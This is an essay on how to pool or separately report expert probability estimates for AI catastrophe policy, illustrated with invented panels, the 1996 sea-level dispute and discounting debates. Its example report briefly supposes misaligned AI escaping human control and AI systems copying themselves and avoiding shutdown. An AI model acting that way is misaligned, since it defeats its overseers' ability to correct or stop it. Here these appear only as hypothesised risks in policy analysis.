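Another of their examples is closer to C and D, because everyone agrees on the conclusion. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will support this only if they believe that the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the device. But two of the three accept each premise, so a group that reasoned from the majority view on each premise would buy the device even though every member opposes it.

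List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that meets a few undemanding conditions can guarantee that consistent people will reach consistent judgements as a group. Their theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements, but Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, apply the same idea to probabilities. They propose pooling the probabilities of basic events first and using the results to calculate the others. People usually judge "rain and heat" by thinking about rain, heat and any connection between them, and a group could reason in the same way. An advantage of using probabilities is that conditions like theirs lead to an average, whereas with yes-or-no judgements they can force the group to adopt one member's views.

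Dietrich and List warn that a consensus about a non-basic event could be "spurious", because the members may not agree on its basis. On that view, C and D's shared 9% should count for less than their answers on the two steps, and the organiser should report 25%. The approach is weak because somebody has to decide which events are basic, and Dietrich and List accept that no purely formal test can do this. If C and D had thought about catastrophe as a whole and made up their answers on the steps afterwards to satisfy the survey, their 9% would be the more basic judgement.

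### A connection that neither expert believes in

Averaging totals can also distort what experts believe. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that asks two experts about famine. Both think a famine would take a drought and political instability together, and both are sure that neither affects the other. Suppose they give these probabilities:

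| | Drought | Instability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Expert 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If drought and instability were independent, the chance of both would be 40% × 40%, or 16%. The averaged figure of 20% commits the agency to the belief that a drought raises the chance of instability from 40% to 50%, which both its experts reject.

The formula for C and D also explains this. The gap disappears only if the experts agree on the probability of drought or on the probability of instability. Unequal weights don't remove it unless one expert gets all the weight. Geometric averaging can also break independence.

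The agency's 50% is a good forecast. If the agency trusts the experts equally and a drought then happens, it should raise its confidence in Expert 2, who thought a drought more likely, from 50% to 75%. Expert 2 also thinks instability more likely, so the chance of instability rises to 50%. But this figure would mislead an agency that could prevent droughts, because preventing one would not affect political stability. Genest and Wagner, the statisticians who proved the general result, concluded that a pooled estimate need not preserve independence. Bradley and colleagues disagree when the experts all judge the events independent because they share the same view of what causes what.

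### Averaging the risk under a pause

An organiser can make a similar mistake with estimates that are conditional on a policy. Expert E thinks a pause is 80% likely and puts the risk of catastrophe if it happens at 5%. Expert F thinks a pause is 10% likely and puts the risk if it happens at 40%. The obvious way to combine the two risks is to average them, which gives 22.5%.

Someone working from published averages might calculate the risk under a pause differently. E gives a 4% chance to a pause followed by a catastrophe (80% × 5%), and so does F (10% × 40%). The panel's averages are therefore 4% for that sequence and 45% for a pause. Dividing 4% by 45% gives a risk of 8.9% under a pause.

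The arithmetic is correct, but it has changed the experts' weights:

*(80 × 5% + 10 × 40%) ÷ (80 + 10) = 8.9%*

E now has eight times as much influence as F only because E thinks a pause is eight times as likely. F's doubt that politicians would agree to a pause isn't evidence that F knows less about what a pause would do.

These weights might make sense if the minister merely heard that a pause had happened. E expected it and F didn't, so the news is some evidence that E understands the world better, though mainly politics. If the minister imposes the pause, it isn't evidence for either expert. Asking E and F to imagine an imposed pause improves their individual answers, but if the organiser then divides one average by another, the result still gives more weight to the expert who thought a pause was more likely.

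The error can be large enough to hide what the experts agree on. Suppose E puts the risk without a pause at 10% and F puts it at 45%, so both think a pause would lower it by 5 points:

| Method | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause | Apparent effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the conditional answers | 22.5% | 27.5% | 5 points lower |
| Average first, then divide | 8.9% | 38.6% | Almost 30 points lower |
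| Average first, then divide, if E and F swap views on how likely a pause is | 36.1% | 16.4% | Almost 20 points higher |

In the last row, E puts the chance of a pause at 10% and F puts it at 80%. Neither has changed their mind about what a pause would do, but in the combined answers a pause now appears to more than double the risk.

Geometric pooling avoids this problem. The geometric mean of the odds for 5% and 40% corresponds to a probability of 15.8%, and pooling E's and F's complete forecasts geometrically before conditioning on a pause gives the same result. But geometric pooling didn't help with C and D, and it gives a lot of influence to anyone whose answer is close to zero. For most panels, averaging the conditional answers directly is simpler and safe enough.

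### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Sometimes every expert recommends the same policy and the minister still has reason to hesitate. A and B, who both gave a headline estimate of 20%, wanted opposite policies because A feared misaligned AI and B feared hostile use. Suppose the minister's staff now propose a single government project to develop AI, without fixing how fast it should go. A is 90% sure that the officials in charge would pause, and B is 90% sure that they would race. Each puts the risk at 9% if the project does what they want and 29% if it does the opposite:

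*0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 29% = 11%*

Both experts endorse the project. Its probability of catastrophe looks much lower than the baseline's 20% and lower than the hedge's 14%. A minister who averages the experts' estimates for each policy would choose the project.

But A and B can't both be right about the officials. B will put the risk at 29% if the project pauses, and A will put it at 29% if the project races. Suppose the organiser pools their beliefs about what the officials will do separately from their beliefs about the effects of pausing or racing. The chance of a pause is then the average of 90% and 10%, or 50%. Whether the project pauses or races, the risk is the average of 9% and 29%, or 19%. The project's overall risk is therefore 19%, barely better than doing nothing and clearly worse than the hedge.

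The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens of the poor country want the bridge because they expect an influx of foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they expect a little extra convenience and no change to their way of life. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this unanimous support as a reason to pay for the bridge.

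He criticizes the Pareto principle, the rule in economics that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. He argues that an observer who relies on other people's judgement needs their reasons as well as their conclusions, and here the reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer has to decide which group is right, and unanimity doesn't help with that. Mongin (2008) draws a parallel with yes-or-no judgements, where he blames the paradoxes on the requirement that a group accept whatever its members unanimously accept.

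In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he will want to fight only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. Both men are that confident. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning, and averaging their values makes either result worth −2, so the duel is a bad idea on the averages although both men want it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would respect unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities.

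The strongest reason to count A and B's agreement is that both want to avoid a catastrophe, whereas the duellists want opposite results. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) discusses a "common-taste" version of the Pareto principle, which respects unanimity whenever people agree about which outcomes are better. A and B meet that condition. Gilboa and colleagues derive a weighted average as their rule for beliefs, and if the organiser applies it to each expert's complete view of the project, the result is 11%. The minister would be overruling every adviser by putting the risk at 19%.

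However, the 11% figure assumes that whichever expert is right about the danger is also right about the officials, and nothing in the example makes that likely. A could be right that misaligned AI is the main threat but wrong that officials would pause, in which case the risk would be 29%. People's wishes, unlike their beliefs, can't be mistaken in this way. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) use this difference to defend trade between people with different tastes while doubting trade that depends on incompatible beliefs, since at least one trader may be wrong.

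They suggest a compromise, which is to count unanimity only if some shared belief could justify the choice for everyone, given their own tastes. A and B have the same tastes, so the rule doesn't strictly exclude their agreement, but an organiser can adapt it by letting each expert keep their own view of what a pause and a race would do. The test is then whether both would still want the project at some single probability of a pause. At any probability between 45% and 55%, both put the project's risk below 20%, so both would prefer it to the baseline. No single probability would make both prefer it to the hedge, because A would need the chance of a pause to be above 75% and B would need it to be below 25%. Their agreement therefore gives the minister some reason to prefer the project to doing nothing, but no reason to prefer it to the hedge.

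The minister could also ask A what the officials would do if B were right about the danger. If A thinks they would follow the evidence and race, and B thinks they would pause if A were right, then the experts really do agree that the officials would choose well, and 11% might be a fair estimate.

An agreement isn't spurious in the sense that matters here just because the experts have different reasons for it. A might support outside testing because it could reveal a misaligned system, and B because it could reveal that a model helps people build weapons, and both can be right.

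Experts who give ranges can mislead a minister even when their ranges are identical. Kurata and Nakamura describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the probability of a certain state of the world lies between 20% and 80%. A reform would be worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in that state, and −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob otherwise. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Neither can rule out that the reform is better for them, Ann because the probability might be near 80% and Bob because it might be near 20%. But the average value of the reform to the two of them is −20 in either state. A panel's unanimous "it might help" may therefore be much weaker support than it seems.

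A legislature can still approve the project. Mongin separates his argument from the democratic principle that a people may do what it decides, whatever its members' reasons. A and B's agreement could give the project enough votes to pass, but it is much weaker as evidence that the project would be safe.

### Combining views about what causes what

Experts may disagree about which factors matter as well as about the probabilities. Bradley and colleagues propose a two-stage method for this. The panel first agrees on a diagram whose arrows show which factors directly affect which others. The organiser then pools the experts' probabilities for each factor, given the factors that point to it, and uses the results to calculate the overall risk. This method would give a risk of 25% for C and D, 22.5% under E and F's pause and 19% under the government project.

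The method has practical advantages. It preserves any independence that follows from the diagram, so the aid agency would not come to believe that droughts cause instability. The organiser can also give climate scientists more weight on rainfall and political scientists more weight on conflict. Finally, the experts make simpler judgements. For one diagram with four yes-or-no factors, each expert gives 9 probabilities, compared with 15 for a complete forecast of every combination.

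Agreeing on the diagram can be difficult. Suppose three AI experts are considering distrust between states, secrecy and racing:

- Expert 1 thinks distrust causes secrecy, which causes racing.
- Expert 2 thinks secrecy causes racing, which causes distrust.
- Expert 3 thinks racing causes distrust, which causes secrecy.

The arrows from distrust to secrecy, from secrecy to racing and from racing to distrust each have two votes out of three. The majority's diagram is therefore a circle, although no expert drew one, and the method can't calculate probabilities from a circle.

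Bradley and colleagues prove that no voting rule entirely avoids this problem. With three or more factors, no rule can meet all four of these conditions: it accepts any set of circle-free diagrams from the experts, it always produces a circle-free diagram, it decides each arrow only by the votes on that arrow without favouring yes or no, and it doesn't let one expert dictate the result.

An organiser can still get round the theorem. If the experts agree on the order of events, and accept that causes come before effects, the combined arrows can't form a circle. Giving each factor a date, such as distrust in 2027, secrecy in 2028 and racing in 2029, would often be enough, and would also let the panel describe a real vicious circle as a sequence. The organiser can also require a large majority for each arrow. With four factors, requiring more than three-quarters of the experts rules out circles.

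A high threshold has a serious drawback, however. Suppose every expert thinks racing makes a catastrophe more likely, but a third of them think it does so through rushed deployment, a third through stolen models and a third through war. No route would win even a simple majority. The diagram would show no connection between racing and catastrophe, even though that connection was the one thing all the experts agreed on. Bradley and colleagues recognise this problem but don't offer a solution.

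They also leave open how to question an expert who rejects the group's diagram. If the diagram has an arrow from secrecy to racing, the organiser will ask how likely racing is if there is secrecy. For an expert who thinks distrust causes both, the answer depends, as it did with a pause, on whether the secrecy is observed or imposed, so the survey has to specify which. The expert could also answer as though the group's diagram were correct, but it is unclear how they would work that out.

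### What a panel organiser can defend

*Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) concludes that no single process is best in all circumstances. An organiser therefore has to choose how to combine the answers, and should publish those choices before seeing any of them. Otherwise someone could average C and D's steps to get an alarming number, or their totals to get a reassuring one.

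The experts should also share their evidence before the final round, because even complete agreement can be misleading if each of them knows something different. Mongin shows this with an urn that contains a few white balls among many black ones. Suppose 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and replace it, and an observer asks both for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Both answer 10%. Only someone who drew a white ball would give that answer, so two white balls were drawn and the true probability is 100%.

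*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this kind of false agreement under the name "complementary ignorance". It could easily affect an AI panel. Suppose a disaster will happen if the safeguards at two companies both fail. Each company has an evaluator who has privately discovered that its safeguards don't work and who gives the other company's safeguards a 10% chance of failing. Both evaluators report a 10% risk, and any average of their answers is also 10%, but together they know enough to conclude that the disaster will happen. In Mongin's example, the two people could both work out the truth just by seeing each other's answers. Real experts would also need to exchange reasons.

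For a chain of steps, the organiser should ask every expert for the steps and the total, calculate the risk both ways and publish both results. If the results are close, as in the six-step example, the choice of method hardly matters. If they differ as much as 9% and 25%, the organiser should go back to C and D and ask whether their answers on one step depend on their answers on another. If so, the average of the totals is easier to defend. If C and D considered each step separately, or if their expertise differs from step to step, the organiser has a better case for pooling the steps.

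For policies, the organiser should average the experts' conditional answers without weighting them by how likely each expert thinks the policy is. The averages also need to include the same experts. If F skipped the question about a pause because a pause seemed too unlikely, the panel's average for a pause would be E's 5% alone.

A survey should also avoid asking about policies that leave the important decision to somebody else. Instead of asking about "a government project", it could ask about one legally required to pause for three years and another legally required to race. A and B would then give opposite answers again, and the minister would know that they had agreed only because they disagreed about what the officials would do.

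## Reporting experts separately

An organiser can also report each expert's answer separately. Environmental risk analysts have recommended this since at least the 1980s for experts who hold rival theories, because the average of their answers may describe a future that none of them expects, as with C and D.

### The sea-level dispute

The best-known argument about reporting experts separately took place in the journal *Climatic Change* in 1996. In *The Risk of Sea Level Rise*, Titus and Narayanan wanted to give coastal engineers, planners and courts the probability that the sea would rise by any given amount. Their model had 35 uncertain quantities, such as how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Twenty climate and ice researchers gave probabilities for the quantities they had studied.

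Each simulation took all its climate assumptions from one climate researcher, all its Antarctic assumptions from one Antarctic researcher, and its polar snowfall assumptions from one researcher on that subject. Within each field, everyone's views had equal weight. The results gave a 50% chance that climate change would raise sea level by more than 34 cm by 2100, and a 1% chance of a rise of more than a metre.

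In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) objected to the averaging, arguing that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. Seven of the study's eight climate researchers accepted the usual estimate that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C, but the eighth, Balling, did not. Equal weighting therefore treated Balling as having a one-in-eight chance of being right.

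But the one-in-eight weight depended on whom Titus and Narayanan invited. They had deliberately included two groups that earlier assessments had left out: climatologists who expected very little warming and glaciologists who feared that the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. If they had invited two more people who agreed with Balling, the weight on his view would have risen from 12.5% to 30%, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the climate.

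Keith thought difficulty in combining experts' opinions should be a "warning flag" that the analyst is attempting the wrong kind of analysis. A cost-benefit analysis of climate change as a whole has to rely on combined opinions, and he thought it would suit only a "benevolent world dictator". Real decisions involve many governments and companies with different interests. He proposed less ambitious analyses that depend less on combining opinions and give more robust results. For AI, a narrow analysis might assess whether screening DNA orders is worth its cost, without estimating the total risk of catastrophe this century.

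Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University, who reviewed the study for the journal, opposed publishing it with the combined result. She wanted further rounds of discussion among the researchers, after which she thought Titus and Narayanan should either give their own probabilities or report each researcher's results separately.

Titus and Narayanan replied that someone has to decide the height of the dike, and for that "a single number is required". In Charleston, South Carolina, larger drainage pipes were worth their cost if the chance of the sea rising a foot within 40 years was above 30%, but nobody could tell the city whether it was. Separate reporting would also have been unwieldy. Almost none of the researchers had covered every part of the model, so their answers could be combined in about 200 ways. Engineers who received 200 sets of probabilities would have averaged them anyway,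 probably by a mathematically wrong method.

Both sides have a good case, but for different readers. A coastal engineer has no control over the world's emissions, so it makes sense for the engineer to average over what they might be. Titus and Narayanan accepted that their probabilities would matter much less to a government deciding whether to cut emissions. An official deciding how much emergency food to store against an AI catastrophe is like the engineer, because the official has to take AI policy as given. A minister choosing between a pause and a race is setting that policy, so an average over possible policies isn't much help.

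### One analysis per expert

The engineer Granger Morgan, who has interviewed experts for policy studies for decades, mostly agrees with Keith. In his 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he advises analysts to show the range of experts' judgements and generally not to combine them. His paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) also considers when combining them makes sense.

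The method goes back to a study of sulphur pollution from coal-fired power stations. Morgan, Morris and colleagues (1984), in *Technical Uncertainty in Quantitative Policy Analysis*, asked leading atmospheric scientists what happens to the sulphur as the wind carries it away, and asked leading health scientists how much harm it does. The sulphur estimates barely depended on which atmospheric scientist they used, but the health estimates varied widely among health scientists. Anyone who wanted to settle the policy question therefore knew that the health effects needed more research.

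Experts can also agree on a well-known number but disagree about the details behind it. A 2009 report from the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, with Morgan as lead author, describes interviews in which all but one of the climate scientists gave similar estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They disagreed much more about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, which some expected to grow and others expected to shrink. The report recommends working out what each expert's views imply, so that decision makers can see whether the differences matter.

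For AI policy, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Fix the outcome, the deadline, the baseline and the policies, so that all the experts answer the same questions.
2. Ask each expert for the probability of catastrophe under every policy.
3. Have the minister decide, before seeing the answers, how large a fall in risk would justify each policy's costs.
4. Apply the minister's judgement to one expert's answers at a time, and note which policy comes out best.
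5. If the same policy comes out best for every expert, recommend it.
6. If it doesn't, replace one part of an expert's answers with another expert's, and see which replacements change the result.

A large disagreement can turn out not to matter at Step 5. If Charleston's experts had put the chance of a one-foot rise in sea level anywhere from 40% to 90%, the city should have bought the larger pipes whichever expert was right. If their estimates had ranged from 10% to 60%, whether to buy the larger pipes would have depended on which expert the city relied on.

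Experts A and B show how step 6 works. Both put the risk at 20%, and they disagree mainly about how to divide it between causes and only slightly about what each policy would do. Suppose A keeps the original shares of 18 points for misaligned AI and 2 for hostile use, but adopts B's view of what the policies would do. A's risk is then about 12% under a pause and 28% under a race. If B keeps the shares of 2 and 18 but adopts A's view of the policies, B's risk is about 28% under a pause and 12% under a race. A still prefers a pause and B still prefers a race, so their disagreement about the policies can be ignored, like the differences among the atmospheric scientists. Research for this minister should concentrate on which cause is more dangerous.

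### The report on one page

Suppose a panel has 20 members. Eight think like A and seven like B, and the other five are sceptics who put the risk close to zero. The minister has decided that the hedge, which combines outside testing with spending on defences, would have to remove at least half a percentage point of risk to be worth its cost. A pause or a race would have to remove at least 2 points. The page would begin by defining the policies and the outcome, for example the death of a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, and might continue like this:

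| | Loss-of-control group (8) | Hostile-use group (7) | Sceptics (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Misaligned AI escapes human control | A state or terrorists use AI as a weapon | None stands out |
| Risk under the baseline | 20% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Risk under a pause | 9% | 29% | 0.1% |
| Risk under a race | 29% | 9% | 0.12% |
| Risk under the hedge | 14% | 14% | 0.08% |
| Preferred policy | Pause | Race | Baseline |
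| Evidence that would change its mind | Alignment methods that work on today's models still work on the next two generations | Rival states accept inspections that could detect secret training | AI systems copy themselves and avoid shutdown outside a test |
| It would then support | The hedge | A joint pause | The hedge |

The preferred policy is the one that comes out best given the group's probabilities and the minister's view of how bad each outcome would be. If some members recommend a different policy, the page should include their recommendation, because it would reveal a disagreement about values.

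The page could give a mean for each policy underneath, for officials who need one number. It should also give the range of answers within each group and explain how the organiser chose the members. Morgan aims to include every major school of thought when choosing experts, so the group sizes of eight, seven and five are not evidence of which group is right.

The evidence has to be specific enough to check later. The study by Rosenberg and colleagues suggests that even good evidence may barely narrow the gap between sceptics and concerned experts. But people can support the same policy while their probabilities remain far apart. Suppose the news that AI systems had copied themselves and avoided shutdown raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 3%. If they thought the hedge would remove a third of that risk, or one percentage point, it would pass the minister's half-point test.

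### Disagreements about facts and values

Economists had a similar argument about the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year it is delayed. The rate matters a lot for climate policy because the costs come now and most of the benefits much later. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists what rate to use, and their answers averaged about 4%.

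Weitzman didn't simply use 4%. He worked out what each answer implied for the present value of a future benefit, and averaged those values. Suppose one economist says 1% and another says 7%, and a project will bring a benefit of $1 million in 100 years:

| Method | Present value |
|---|---|
| Discount at 1% | $370,000 |
| Discount at 7% | $1,150 |
| Average the two present values | $185,000 |
| Average the rates to 4%, then discount | $20,000 |

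Averaging the present values makes the project worth about nine times as much as averaging the rates. It gives the same value as a single rate of 1.7%. This equivalent rate falls further as the delay grows, because the present value at 7% soon adds almost nothing to the average. Weitzman's rates fell from about 4% for the next few years to about zero beyond 300 years.

Freeman and Groom (2015), in *Positively Gamma Discounting*, showed that the right method depends on why the economists disagree. If the economists are all forecasting the same fact, such as future interest rates, with independent errors, the average of 2,000 forecasts would typically miss by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though individual answers spread by about 3 points. A government could then use a rate near 4%, and should lower it only slowly for longer delays. If the economists disagree about values, such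 as how much the welfare of future generations should count, surveying more economists would not reduce the spread, and Weitzman's method is easier to defend.

The same calculation applies to AI if a survey asks for the risk per year, because annual risks compound just as discount rates do. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%. The first expert's figure implies a 90% chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe, and the second's implies 13%. Those chances average 52%, but averaging the annual risks first, to 1.05%, gives 35%.

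The better figure is 35% if the experts are making independent errors about one quantity, and 52% if they hold rival theories and either could be right. The persistent gap between sceptics and concerned experts suggests rival theories. Morgan says analysts should "definitely not" combine experts' probabilities before putting them into a non-linear model. Compounding is non-linear, so he would report the 90% and the 13% separately, which avoids having to choose between 35% and 52%.

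Values need different treatment. Two advisers could agree on every fact and still disagree about a pause. In one hypothetical case, the pause would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 5 percentage points, which saves 40 million lives in expectation, but it would delay medical treatments that would have saved 30 million. One adviser counts all these lives equally and supports the pause. The other believes that a government has a special duty to people who are already ill, so gives their lives double weight and opposes the pause. An organiser who averaged the two weights would count each patient as 1.5 people, for a total of 45 million, and would advise against the pause.

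That average would make the answer to a moral question depend on which advisers the organiser happened to invite, and experts on AI have no special authority on how to weigh patients against future victims. The procedure therefore takes probabilities from the experts and leaves the minister to weigh the harms. If a survey's only question is "Should the government pause?", each answer combines a probability with a value judgment, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

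### Favourite experts and arbitrary groups

A minister who already wanted a race could read the one-page report, quote the hostile-use group and ignore everyone else. But averaging also allows favouritism, because somebody has to choose the panel and the weights. Cooke's *Expert Judgment* gives an example from a study of deaths caused by fine particles in the air. The median estimate was a 0.97% rise in deaths for each extra microgram per cubic metre when all the experts had equal weight, but 0.60% when experts who had done better on test questions had more weight. A minister could choose between these figures without naming a favourite expert, and few readers would notice. If the report shows the groups side by side, readers can at least ask the minister why the other groups are wrong.

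Separate columns can also make a fringe view look respectable. In a report on sea level with one column for each school of thought, Balling's view would have had as much space as the view of seven colleagues. The organiser can print the size of each group, but then readers may treat the sizes as probabilities, which is the mistake Keith warned about. This problem is harder and has no neat solution. The best an organiser can do is publish each group's reasons as well, so that readers can judge a view by its arguments.

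Separate reporting can also hide disagreement, depending on how the experts are grouped. If the organiser had grouped the panel by headline estimate, the experts who think like A and those who think like B would have formed one "concerned" group. Its averages would have been 20% under the baseline, 18% under a pause and 20% under a race, which would again have hidden the conflict between them. Grouping by preferred policy would hide cases where experts support the same policy for contradictory reasons.

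In a report about policy, it is probably safest to group experts by the pattern of their estimates across all the policies. The organiser should fix the grouping rule before seeing the answers and publish the individual answers without names, so that others can try different groups. On a small panel, however, colleagues may recognise someone from the answers alone.

Keeping experts separate can also be a lot of work. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on predicting how long patients will live, points out that a separate analysis for each expert can be burdensome and leave the decision maker with too many scenarios. Twenty experts who each answer for four policies produce a manageable 80 numbers. But if five specialists in alignment, four in biology and three in international relations each cover only their own subject, their answers can be combined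 in 60 ways, much like the 200 combinations in the sea-level study.

The sulphur study suggests a sensible compromise. The organiser can test which disagreements change the preferred policy, report those separately and average the rest.

Reporting experts separately can't make up for expertise that none of them has. Morgan warns that people may know a lot about a subject and still be unable to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. The risk under a pause depends heavily on what the Chinese government would do, so the 9% and the 29% in the table may both be far from the truth.

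### Choosing a policy that every group can tolerate

With three recommendations in hand, the government still has to choose a policy. It could look for one that does tolerably well whichever group is right. Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, favours such strategies for climate change, where he doubts that anyone can understand the whole system in time.

A common way to make the idea exact is to calculate each policy's regret, which is how much higher the risk would be than under the best available policy. The minister then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In percentage points, the regrets for the invented panel are:

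| Policy | If the loss-of-control group is right | If the hostile-use group is right | If the sceptics are right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | 11 | 0.02 | 11 |
| Pause | 0 | 20 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Race | 20 | 0 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Hedge | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Under this rule, the minister chooses the hedge without having to say how likely each group is to be right. But when there is good evidence about those likelihoods, ignoring them can lead to a riskier choice. If the minister is 90% sure that the loss-of-control group is right and 10% sure that the hostile-use group is, the risk of catastrophe is 11% with a pause and 14% with the hedge. Choosing the hedge therefore adds 3 percentage points of risk, or 24 million expected deaths if a catastrophe would kill 800 million people.

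The rule also gives a lot of power to anyone with an extreme view. Suppose another expert joins the panel and puts the risk at 60% under the hedge and 30% under each of the other policies, perhaps because they believe outside testers would leak the most dangerous models. The hedge's largest regret rises to 30 points, and the rule now selects the baseline, which the loss-of-control and hostile-use groups both consider much worse than the hedge. Averaging would still clearly favor the hedge if the minister gave the newcomer 1% of their confidence and split the rest equally between those two groups. The average risk would then be 14.5% under the hedge and 20.1% under the baseline.

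So someone has to decide whose views are plausible enough to count, and leaving an expert out gives them a weight of zero. The minister can make the rule depend less on that decision by asking how much weight an extreme view would need to change the choice. Here the newcomer's view would need a weight of about 17% to make the baseline as good as the hedge. The hedge is better at a weight of 1% or 5%, so the minister doesn't have to know which of those is right.

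Morgan wants strategies that are adaptive as well as robust, meaning that they change as evidence comes in. The last two rows of the one-page report could help. A government could adopt the hedge now and commit to negotiating a joint pause if rival states accepted inspections. It would need to build the inspection system and keep some ability to slow its companies down, which would cost money even if the inspections never happened. The hostile-use group would have a reason to support that spending, because it could make a pause safe by their own standards.
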